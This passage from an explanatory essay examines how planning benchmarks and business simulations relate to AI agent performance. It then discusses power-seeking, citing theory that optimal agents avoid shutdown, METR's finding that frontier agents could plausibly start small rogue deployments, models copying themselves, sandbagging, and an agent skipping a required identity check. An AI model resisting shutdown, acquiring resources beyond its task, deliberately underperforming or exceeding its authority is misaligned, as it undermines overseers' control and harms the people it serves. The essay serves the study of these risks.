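at the agreed price. By cutting its price, Sol earns $0.64N for a day. If the rivals simply match $2.14, Sol then earns one cent less on each bottle than under the agreement, and it takes about four months for that to use up the first day's extra money. If they start a price war that wipes out all profit, the extra money is gone in about two days. A planner that looks only at tomorrow's sales will cut the price in both cases. The choice also involves breaking a promise, which matters for questions about deception but is separate from whether the model predicted its rivals correctly.

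The final balance doesn't directly measure how well a model predicts its rivals' behaviour. A model can win by finding cheaper suppliers, without considering its rivals. Evaluators could ask each model to forecast its rivals' prices before it sets its own, then score the forecasts. They could also add a rival that follows a fixed rule, such as always matching the previous day's lowest price, and test whether the model learns to exploit it.

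A model's success running a business alone is not a very good predictor of its success against opponents either. GPT-5.5 averaged about $3,400 less than Claude Opus 4.7 in the ordinary test but beat it in the Arena, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, which cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One result against one set of rivals could be luck, but there are good reasons to expect the rankings to differ. For example, a cautious model may do well against suppliers but badly in a price war.

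Competitive games often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Here $E_A$ is player A's expected score, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 0.91 per game.

A single rating can't describe every pattern of results. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If they play equally often, all three end up with about the same rating, and the formula predicts even matches even though the winner of each is certain. Ratings also depend on who else is playing, so a model that exploits one common mistake will have a high rating only while its opponents keep making it.

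Researchers can use Pokémon to test reasoning about opponents separately from long-term planning. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) has one track for battles, in which players have incomplete information and must anticipate each other, and another for finishing the long role-playing game as fast as possible. A model that does well in the long game but badly in battles probably has more trouble with opponents than with planning ahead.

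### Was it the strategy?

An agent can lose money because it chose a bad strategy, or because it forgot an order, misread its accounts or stopped using its tools, and the final balance doesn't show which of these happened.

One way to tell these apart is to keep the model and change the software around it, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. The CEO-Bench researchers also did this, running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex instead of their own simple harness. The agents acted much less often and earned less. The researchers suspect that the assistants' instructions caused the drop, because they are written for programming. The researchers' own harness can also affect scores. It clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a file of the agent's own notes, so a model that strategises well but takes bad notes would do badly.

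Evaluators can also supply whatever they think the model lacks, such as a perfect set of accounts for a vending agent or information about how demand responds to price. If the agent's profits then jump, it was short of information or bookkeeping skill, but if they barely change, the problem is more likely its decisions.

CEO-Bench also asks agents each week to predict their cash four weeks ahead, and the stronger models made smaller errors early in the simulation. An agent that predicts its cash accurately but still goes bankrupt understands the business but makes bad decisions. The researchers also used cruder measures. They timed how soon the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files after the competitor first improved its product, and counted how often agents wrote "if" as a sign of contingency planning. A model could do well on both by writing longer notes.

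The best test would return a simulator to day 100, change one decision, and run it forward again many times. This is impossible with a real business. If a different price on that day usually saves the company, the original price was a strategic mistake; otherwise, the failure had another cause. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they fixed an agent's first action, but their tasks were much shorter than a simulated year.

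### What a score needs beside it

A profit or loss means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is doing nothing. Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models start real businesses with real money, shows why this baseline matters. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help.

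| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports on a 77-hour test in which AI ran 15 real companies and none made a profit. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything, above a model that found eleven customers. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The pessimism was reasonable, though, given only 77 hours to recover the cost of a website and advertising. A longer test might reverse the ranking of these two models.

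Simple rules are a more demanding baseline, but evaluators should give the rules and the models the same amount of practice. Evaluators could choose a rule's settings in one set of simulated markets and then compare the rule with the models in a different set.

Human scores are harder to get, because few people will spend weeks running a simulated vending machine. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't think people could do much better than the agent now running the company's real machine. He may well be right, but nobody has measured it. Business schools have better data, since their students play strategy simulations every year. In one comparison, some models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average MBA class. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than both those models and the class, though they are better at most other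 things. They tended to invest too much in the existing business and too little in future growth.

Even with good baselines, a simulated market runs on invented rules. CEO-Bench reduces a product to a single quality score and leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Changing the competitor's strength can make the task much easier or harder, so the number of models that go bankrupt depends partly on that setting. Andon Labs acknowledges that the models identified the setting as a simulation, and that its tests provide individual observations more than a sound basis for comparing models' trustworthiness.

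Repeating a run in the same market reduces the effect of luck, but a model may still do well every time only because it happens to suit the way that simulator's customers react to prices. Evaluators could test for this by varying the market's rules, for example by making customers care more about quality in one market and more about price in another, and checking whether the same models still do best.

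## Do planning scores predict how well a model works as an agent?

Simulated businesses are slow and expensive to run, and even ordinary agent tasks cost far more than puzzles. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one PlanBench question costs 0.7 cents, while one task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, costs $1.19. If planning puzzles predicted how well a model works as an agent, developers could check every version of a model cheaply, and safety researchers could estimate what a model could do with tools before giving it any.

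Whether the puzzles are good for this is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Suppose models with high planning scores also turn out to be good agents. There are several possible reasons:

- Agent work needs planning, and the puzzles measure it.
- Both scores follow general ability. Newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so an algebra test would predict agent scores just as well.
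- The pattern holds only among the models someone happened to test. For instance, the companies that train hardest on coding tasks may also be the ones that train on puzzles.

To separate planning from general ability, researchers can check how much planning scores add once they know how good a model is at other things. Let $P$ be the planning score, $A$ the agent score and $G$ a measure of general ability. The correlation between $P$ and $A$ that remains after allowing for $G$ is

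$$r_{PA \cdot G} = \frac{r_{PA} - r_{PG}\,r_{AG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PG}^2)(1 - r_{AG}^2)}}.$$

If planning and agent scores correlate at 0.8, but general ability correlates at 0.9 with planning scores and 0.85 with agent scores, the correlation between planning and agent scores falls to about 0.15 after controlling for general ability. The raw correlation of 0.8 would then be almost no evidence that planning ability in particular predicts agent performance.

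Researchers can test whether a pattern holds beyond their sample by predicting the scores of models from companies they left out. The best evidence would come from changing only a model's planning and seeing whether it becomes a better agent.

### Predicting agent scores from cheap questions

Song and colleagues gave 14 models questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks, including PlanBench, ACPBench, and tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and image reading. They used the models' answers to 100 of these questions to try to predict their scores on four agent benchmarks.

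For each agent benchmark, their program, PACE, chooses 100 questions. Some are the questions on which models' results have the strongest rank correlation, positive or negative, with their agent scores. PACE chooses the rest by multiplying that correlation by a measure of how much a question contributes to the main differences between models. It then predicts a model's agent score from a weighted sum of its answers. To test PACE, the researchers left out one model, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model.

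| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error | Rank correlation | PlanBench questions among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 37 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs reported partly in images | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 22 |
| SWT-Bench | Write tests that expose a bug | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 56 |

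The average error was 3.8 points, and the average rank correlation was 0.81. PACE identified the better agent in 84% of pairs, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of running the agent tasks. With only 25 questions, the error was still just 4.0 points. This is accurate enough to help a developer choose which of several models to test in full.

### Do the planning questions do the work?

PlanBench questions filled 122 of the 400 places across the four predictions, while ACPBench questions filled at most 11. PlanBench makes up about 7% of the questions in the pool, so random selection would have given it about 7 places in each hundred. It filled far more than that for three of the agent benchmarks, and exactly 7 for SWE-bench Verified.

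This is some evidence that planning questions are informative, but the other choices are a reason for caution. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 questions came from two image tests, VisualPuzzles and VisualWebBench, although the bug-fixing tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models well, while most of the models already handle the coding questions. PlanBench questions may likewise predict agent scores because they are hard enough to separate good models from very good ones, rather than because they test planning.

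A question can also seem to predict agent performance by luck. If 6 of 13 models answer a question correctly and it has nothing to do with agent work, those six will still be exactly the best or exactly the worst six agents about once in every 860 such questions. The pool has tens of thousands of questions, so dozens could look like perfect predictors by chance. Lucky questions shouldn't help predict the performance of a model that the researchers left out, so the low error shows that the hundred questions are predictive as a set, but not which of them are useful.

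The left-out models weren't very new to the program either, since 11 of the 14 had a close relative in the sample. Examples of such pairs are Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Kimi K2 and K2.5. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models designed or trained differently.

Song and colleagues don't report rerunning PACE's selection with PlanBench and ACPBench removed from the pool. If the error stayed near 4 points without them, planning questions would add little beyond general ability. If it rose, especially for SWT-Bench and GAIA, the planning questions would be measuring something that the other 17 benchmarks miss.

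### Planning inside an agent's own work

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored how well models planned while working as agents. Fifteen models from eight families served simulated bank customers with requests such as blocking a stolen card or raising a cash-machine limit. Each model had about 97 conversations. An automatic annotator scored seven parts of the work without access to the model's identity. The planning score depended on whether the order of actions followed the task's dependencies and the bank's rules. Other scores covered the choice of actions and recovery from errors.

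The researchers then tried to predict these marks from seven general benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, reading long documents and following instructions. None is a planning benchmark, so the study tests how far general ability goes by itself. They left out a whole family at a time, which is stricter than leaving out one model. Their measure of success was

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (t_m - \hat{t}_m)^2}{\sum_m (t_m - \bar{t}_m)^2},$$

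where $t_m$ is model $m$'s actual mark, $\hat{t}_m$ is the prediction and $\bar{t}_m$ is the average mark of the models used for training. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0.

The resulting $Q^2$ was 0.44 for action choice, 0.41 for planning and 0.18 for recovery. Guo and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks partly predict what agents do. For planning, even this may overstate the link, because the predicted and actual marks had a rank correlation of only 0.13. Much of the planning $Q^2$ comes from one model, MiniMax M3, which scored far below the others on two of the benchmarks and also had the lowest planning mark. Leaving it out of the sum lowers the $Q^2$ to about 0.16, calculated from the published errors. The benchmark scores were enough to pick out the weakest planner but were little help in ranking the other 14 models.

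Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition tasks than the best classical planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, yet it had the second-lowest planning mark in the bank, ten points below the prediction. Every time the researchers restarted a conversation from the same point, it permanently blocked a stolen card without the required identity check, even when the prompt told it to work out the applicable requirements before acting. A PDDL file lists each precondition next to its action, whereas the agent at the bank has to find the rule in a policy and remember that it applies. The other models didn't take the same PDDL test, so this is a single example rather than a comparison of rankings.

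The researchers also predicted how well each model completed the banking tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Information used | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training models | 8.5 | – |
| General benchmarks | 6.9 | 0.42 |
| Marks for observed conduct | 4.8 | 0.69 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.78 |

Marks for observed conduct predicted task scores much better than the benchmarks did. But the conduct marks and the task scores come from the same conversations, so an agent that skips an identity check can lose points on both. A harder and more useful test would use the conduct marks from banking to predict success in another job, such as booking flights.

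The gaps between the models' predicted and actual performance were fairly stable for overall conduct. When the researchers split the tasks into two groups, the gaps in one group had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the gaps in the other. For planning alone, the correlation was 0.42, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.61, so the study can't establish that a model that plans worse than expected on some banking tasks will also do so on others.

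### What a dozen models can show

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that general benchmarks were nearly useless for predicting agent scores. It compared about a dozen models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on four agent benchmarks. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

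The negative correlations don't mean that knowing more makes a model a worse agent. With 12 models and no true relationship at all, the sample correlation would fall anywhere between −0.57 and 0.57 in 95% of studies. The models were also very similar on the general tests, and a narrow range of scores hides real relationships. If the true correlation is $r$ and the sample has only a fraction $u$ of the normal spread, the expected correlation is about

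$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

A true correlation of 0.8 drops to 0.32 in a sample with a quarter of the normal spread.

The comparison also mixes two versions of each model. The general scores come from base models, which have only learned to predict text, while the agent scores come from versions with further training, which can greatly improve a model's agent skills. PACE avoids this problem by giving both kinds of test to the same finished model, which may help explain why its results look so much better. PACE can also pick the best 100 questions, which must also help.

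Qin and colleagues had more success with questions they made from real agent runs, such as choosing the next step in fixing a bug. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had to leave out some of the base models, which weren't public. The new benchmark also mixes planning questions with others, such as locating a bug or citing a source. The results suggest that questions drawn from the agent's task predict performance better than general ones, but they don't show how well planning questions predict it on their own.

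One of the banking results shows how a few models can create a pattern. Across all 15 models, skill at following formatting instructions correlated at −0.75 with recovery from errors. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest formatting scores and the highest recovery scores. Among the 12 models not made by Anthropic, the correlation was −0.42, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero with so few models.

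### Do agents follow their own plans?

A planning test would be a poor guide to how agents act if they wrote good plans and then ignored them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry out the task in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the prompt. The tasks covered household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks, and SWE-bench Verified. A program checked whether the agent carried out every plan step that the program could score, in the planned order, and allowed extra actions in between.

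Models kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs. The lowest rate was for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs, and the highest was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of the website sets. Models kept to long plans least often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Longer plans have more steps to miss, but that explains only part of the drop. If every step carried the same risk, the rate for the shorter plans would imply about 28% for plans with six or seven steps.

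The exact percentages are unreliable because the program's agreement with two human raters was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters agreed with each other at only 0.35, so people also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan.

Leaving the plan wasn't always a mistake, since an agent should change its plan when, for example, it finds the fridge empty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 27% of the household runs but succeeded in 48%, so it succeeded after departing from the plan in at least a fifth of those runs.

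Oota and colleagues also built software that forces the model to work in a particular way. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on the household tasks.

| How the agent worked | Success |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% |
| One step at a time, with the plan revised after each | 63% |
| Plan divided into subgoals | 84% |
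| Several plans carried out, best result chosen | 92% |

The last method has the advantage of several attempts. Choosing the best of three ordinary runs in the same way closed only part of the gap. Every row uses the same model, yet its success varies by a factor of two. A planning score for the model alone can't predict this variation.

When another model graded the plans, the grades were at best weakly correlated with task success, with a correlation never above 0.18. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans got high grades, averaging between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, so the grades varied little, which limits how well they could predict success. A better judge might also find faults that this one missed.

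### Planning failures and execution failures

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure planning separately from the rest of an agent's work. They gave 12 models 4,209 problems that required planning tool use, and another model judged the answers. In some problems, the model writes the whole plan in advance. In others, it sees earlier actions and their results and chooses only the next step. All 12 models did better at choosing the next step. GPT-4o got 58% of those problems right but only 20% of the whole plans, while Gemini 3 Pro got 80% and 71%. Whole plans usually failed because they broke an instruction or constraint, while next steps usually failed because of faulty logic.

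The researchers then ran an experiment close to the one needed to test construct validity. Three models wrote and carried out plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that also includes the banking tasks. In a second condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, the model revised it, and the same agent software carried out the new version.

| Model | Correct plans | Average reward (0 to 1) |
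|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Correct plans became much more common, and the agents did slightly better. The result supports the claim that planning matters to agents, since only the plan changed. It also suggests that bad plans weren't the main obstacle on these tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.58 when fewer than a third of its plans were correct, so it must often have done quite well with a faulty one. However, the experiment doesn't show that better planning caused the whole gain, because Gemini 3 Pro is a stronger model than the three it was helping, and its criticism may have explained the task as well as improved the plan.

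Ranking models by planning score can give nearly the opposite order from ranking them by task completion. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has tasks that combine several errands, such as checking holiday dates, choosing a destination and finding a hotel. A model first selects tools from a collection of 141 and then schedules their use. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o chose tools best, scoring 87%, but completed only 45% of the work. GLM-4.5 scored 79% for tool choice and completed 65%. Among the five strongest of the seven models, the rankings for tool choice and completion have a correlation of −0.9.

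GPT-4o made its tool calls in about two rounds, often several at once, while GLM-4.5 took 35 rounds and could use each result before making its next call. Choosing tools is only a small part of planning, and the top four models scored within three points of one another on it, but anyone who chose a model by that score alone would have chosen the wrong one.

### Dropping the assumptions of classical planning

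Classical planning assumes a simpler world than the one agents work in. PDDL scores would still be a good guide to which model to use only if removing an assumption changed how hard the problems were but not how the models ranked. In the table, "not isolated" means that none of these benchmarks removes only that assumption.

| Classical assumption | Nearest evidence without it | Change in the order of models |
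|---|---|---|
| The plan is complete before the first action | Whole plans and next steps in the Agent Planning Benchmark | Almost none |
| A plan succeeds or fails, with nothing between | Partial credit in the same benchmark | None, apart from ties |
| Actions always work | Broken tools in the same benchmark | Some |
| Nobody else acts | Vending-Bench 2 and its Arena | One pair of models changed places |
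| The planner sees the whole state | Tasks with missing information | Not isolated |
| The rules are known | ARC-AGI-3 | Not isolated |
| The goal never changes | – | Not isolated |
| Timing doesn't matter | TPS-Bench | Not isolated |

**Planning in advance.** In the scores published by Sun and colleagues, models' results on writing whole plans and on choosing the next step have a rank correlation of 0.98. This is the best evidence that a test can drop the assumption of planning in advance without changing how models rank. However, the earlier steps in each record were already correct, so no model had to deal with its own mistakes. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' simulator, where mistakes did affect later steps, GPT-4o solved about half as many tasks acting step by step as it did planning in advance.

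Giving credit for nearly correct plans does not change how the models rank. That credit measures the quality of a written plan, which is different from partial success in results, such as a business making half the profit it hoped for.

**Unreliable actions.** In some problems, a tool returned an error and the model had to switch to a substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth at choosing the next step but tenth at switching tools, while Qwen3-VL-235B rose from sixth to second. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. Handling one visible error is also much simpler than planning when outcomes are random. According to its paper, the benchmark has no random outcomes and doesn't test how models update their beliefs.

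The only evidence on how other actors affect performance is one Arena result, in which GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 even though Opus 4.7 earns more when each model runs a vending machine alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct whole plans more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it recognised only 19% of the tasks that lacked necessary information, while Gemini recognised 65%. Refusing an impossible task is useful, but a good agent would often look for the missing facts, and these problems don't test that.

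**Unknown rules, changing goals and timing.** ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal, so its scores can't separate their effects. TPS-Bench measures time, but its tasks differ from classical problems in many other ways. None of these comparisons includes a changing goal.

Comparing existing benchmarks won't fill the gaps, because any two differ in too many ways. Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench both hide what customers want and reward profit after a long simulation, but Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 in the first, while its best run in the second fell far short of GPT-5.5's. A reversal like this between two similar tests could easily be mistaken for the effect of a differing assumption.

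### A study that would separate them

A better study would start with one set of problems and change one rule at a time. Blocksworld would do for a first attempt, but new domains would be better because models have seen so much of Blocksworld in training. In one version, the hand drops a block one time in ten. In another, the model sees only the top block of each tower. A third leaves one effect of an action out of the description, a fourth changes the goal halfway through, and a fifth adds a second hand that moves blocks toward a different goal. To test timing, the model could control two hands whose actions take different lengths of time. Every version, including the original, should let the model act step by step, so that the changed rule is the only difference.

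The versions need to be about equally hard. If every model fails one version, the ranking on that version is mostly luck. The researchers could adjust the number of blocks until the average model solves about half the problems in each version.

They should also run every version twice. Test scores are noisy, so even two tests of exactly the same ability won't rank models identically. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the correlations of each test with its own repeat, the highest correlation to expect between them is about

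$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

If each test correlates at 0.8 with a repeat of itself, a correlation of 0.8 between the two tests is not evidence that they rank models differently. Without repeat runs, it is hard to tell whether the 0.77 correlation for broken tools reflects a real change in ranking or only noise.

The same models would then do real agent work, such as the banking tasks, and take a test of general ability that involves no planning. The partial correlation would show which version of Blocksworld, if any, predicts the work better than general ability does. But finding a partial correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 models, and there aren't that many leading models with independent training.

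Training experiments avoid this limit. Researchers could train half the copies of an open-weight model on planning problems and the other half on equally difficult problems in another subject, such as algebra, then test them all on the same agent tasks. If the copies trained on planning became better agents than the others, and improved most on jobs where the order of steps matters, general ability could not easily explain the difference.

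## What does planning ability imply about power-seeking?

If practice on planning puzzles makes a model a better agent, the agent will be better at pursuing any goal, including one its developers never intended. AI safety researchers worry in particular that a good planner with a lasting goal may work out that money, computing power or staying switched on would help, and pursue those too. Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what a task calls for.

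### The instrumental argument

The argument is that a machine might seek power because power is useful for its other goals, whether or not it would enjoy power. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. Philosophers call such a subgoal instrumental. Nick Bostrom's list of subgoals that would serve almost any final goal includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, and preventing changes to one's own goals.

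Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out three conditions that a system would have to meet before this argument applied to it in a worrying way:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
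- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, and it uses those predictions when it plans.

A system can meet one condition without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans agentically by Carlsmith's standard, but it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan or a valid PDDL plan on request may not be planning agentically, since it need not be choosing its words to advance an objective.

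Carlsmith's central claim is that a system that meets all three conditions and sometimes plans in pursuit of flawed objectives will by default also seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He calls this an empirical claim and describes how it could turn out false. For example, a power-grid controller with a flawed objective, which sends electricity to only one of two towns, might plan carefully for that town without ever considering taking over more computers or resisting the engineers. Training could produce this habit, because developers penalise any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy to achieve, since the controller would have to keep overlooking options that its own model of the world shows to be useful.

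In 2021, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised it to over 10%. He describes these personal estimates as highly unstable.

Carlsmith's example of a trained system seeking resources is an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither side earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to control them. The hiders blocked the entrances to their room, the seekers used a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away beforehand. In another version, the hiders locked up every block and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

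This shows training can produce resource-seeking that nobody directly rewarded. It doesn't show much about planning, because trial and error over many games could produce the same behaviour in an agent that never looks ahead. Controlling the ramps was also a legitimate way to play, and nothing in the training discouraged it.

### A theorem about optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, which has a fixed set of states and known probabilities that each action will lead to each new state. A reward function assigns every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it earns the most total reward, with reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. When $\gamma$ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, and when $\gamma$ is close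 to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

A small example shows why such agents tend to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through a waiting state, then picks one of three final states and remains there. Now give each state a random reward. For an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1, switching off is best only if "off" has the highest reward of the four places where it could end up, which happens one time in four. With $n$ final states to choose from, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is

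$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

An agent with $\gamma = 0$ compares "off" only with the waiting state, so it prefers to stay on just half the time, however large $n$ is. The tendency to prefer staying on therefore depends on looking ahead, which is why planning ability matters to the argument.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could earn from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

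$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can get under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2 and the waiting state has a power of 3/4.

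The general result doesn't require random rewards. It covers every way of rearranging a given reward function's rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, if the options after action $a$ include a copy of the options after action $b$, then at least as many rearrangements favour $a$ as favour $b$. An agent in a terminal state such as shutdown can only stay there, so agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid such states. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them are very different from the game's score.

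Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador suspect that the worry about power-seeking comes from projecting human instincts onto machines. The theorem is evidence against this, because the agent in the example has no instincts and still usually does better by avoiding shutdown. But language models are very different from the agents the theorem covers.

"Most reward functions" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Their agents also see the whole state of a finite world and act optimally in it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most a fixed margin. This covers nearly optimal agents, but a model that fails half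 of its long tasks may be far from optimal.

A more basic gap is that the theorem concerns agents that maximise a reward function. Developers use rewards to adjust a language model's weights, but the finished model may not be optimising for that reward or any other single quantity. Power in the formal sense also differs from power over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies would disempower others, and they give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem is a good reason to take the instrumental argument seriously for far-sighted optimisers, but it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is one.

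### From a planning score to power-seeking

For a model's planning ability to end in a successful grab for power, the model needs a goal that calls for power ($G$), enough access to act ($A$), the ability to find a workable plan ($F$) and the ability to carry it out ($C$). The probability of all four is

$$P(G)\;P(A \mid G)\;P(F \mid G, A)\;P(C \mid G, A, F).$$

Other researchers divide the problem in a similar way. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates the source of a threat from the capability that enables it and from the environment where the system runs. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists planning as one of several capabilities that deception needs, and treats incentives and outside triggers as separate causes.

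| What the model needs | Tests that bear on it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A workable plan | Competition tasks in PDDL, ARC-AGI-3, TravelPlanner | Whether it could plan against people who resist |
| The ability to carry it out | METR's time horizon, SWE-bench, Vending-Bench 2, CEO-Bench | Whether it could do so while someone tries to stop it |
| A goal that calls for power | No planning test | Everything, because the tester supplies the goal |
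| Access | No planning test | Everything, because access depends on permissions and monitoring |

None of the planning scores measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, because the tests set the goal. A PDDL file states it, and Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to make money. GPT-6 Astra's high balance is evidence that it can acquire resources when asked, but it doesn't show whether the model would acquire them when the task didn't call for it. Two models with the same balance could behave quite differently in that situation.

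Planning mistakes can also look like power-seeking. When Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped the identity check in the banking tasks, it exceeded its authority, but the most likely reason is that it failed to apply a rule.

Planning ability and the motive to seek power aren't completely independent. An agent with a three-week assignment has more use for continued operation and spare computing power than one with a three-minute assignment, even if its only goal is to finish the job. Longer tasks therefore strengthen the instrumental incentive to seek power without giving the model a lasting goal of its own.

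### The argument from inability

Some people find it reassuring that models plan badly. Their reasoning holds if a model would almost certainly fail even when trying its hardest, with all the access it will have when deployed, because the product above is then tiny whatever the model's goals are. Kambhampati's joke that a simple planning problem would stop a rogue GPT-4 is an early version of this argument.

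That reassurance didn't last long, because reasoning models soon solved problems of that kind. When a model passes such a test, we lose an upper limit on how dangerous it could be. But passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because its goals and access are as uncertain as before.

METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

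METR based this conclusion on more than task length. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. So the limit METR found is in skills that PDDL problems don't test and most software tasks barely test.

METR describes its limit as a scenario and sets no cut-off in hours or planning score. Shanghai AI Lab uses "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and "red lines", which call for suspending development or deployment. In mid-2025 the lab tested 18 models, none of which is close to the frontier now. No model crossed a red line, but several reasoning models crossed a yellow line for copying themselves to other machines or for strategic deception.

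A fixed limit on task length would have gone out of date just as quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI puts o1's time horizon at 40 minutes in December 2024. A developer who argued then that its models were safe because they couldn't manage one-hour tasks would have needed a new argument by August 2025, when GPT-5 passed that mark. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Developers have since released much stronger models, so METR's findings from early 2026 may not hold for them.

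It is also hard to show that a model can't plan. Scores can rise sharply when a model gets a better memory or a verifier, so a test without them can underestimate what the model could do with them. A model might also underperform on purpose.

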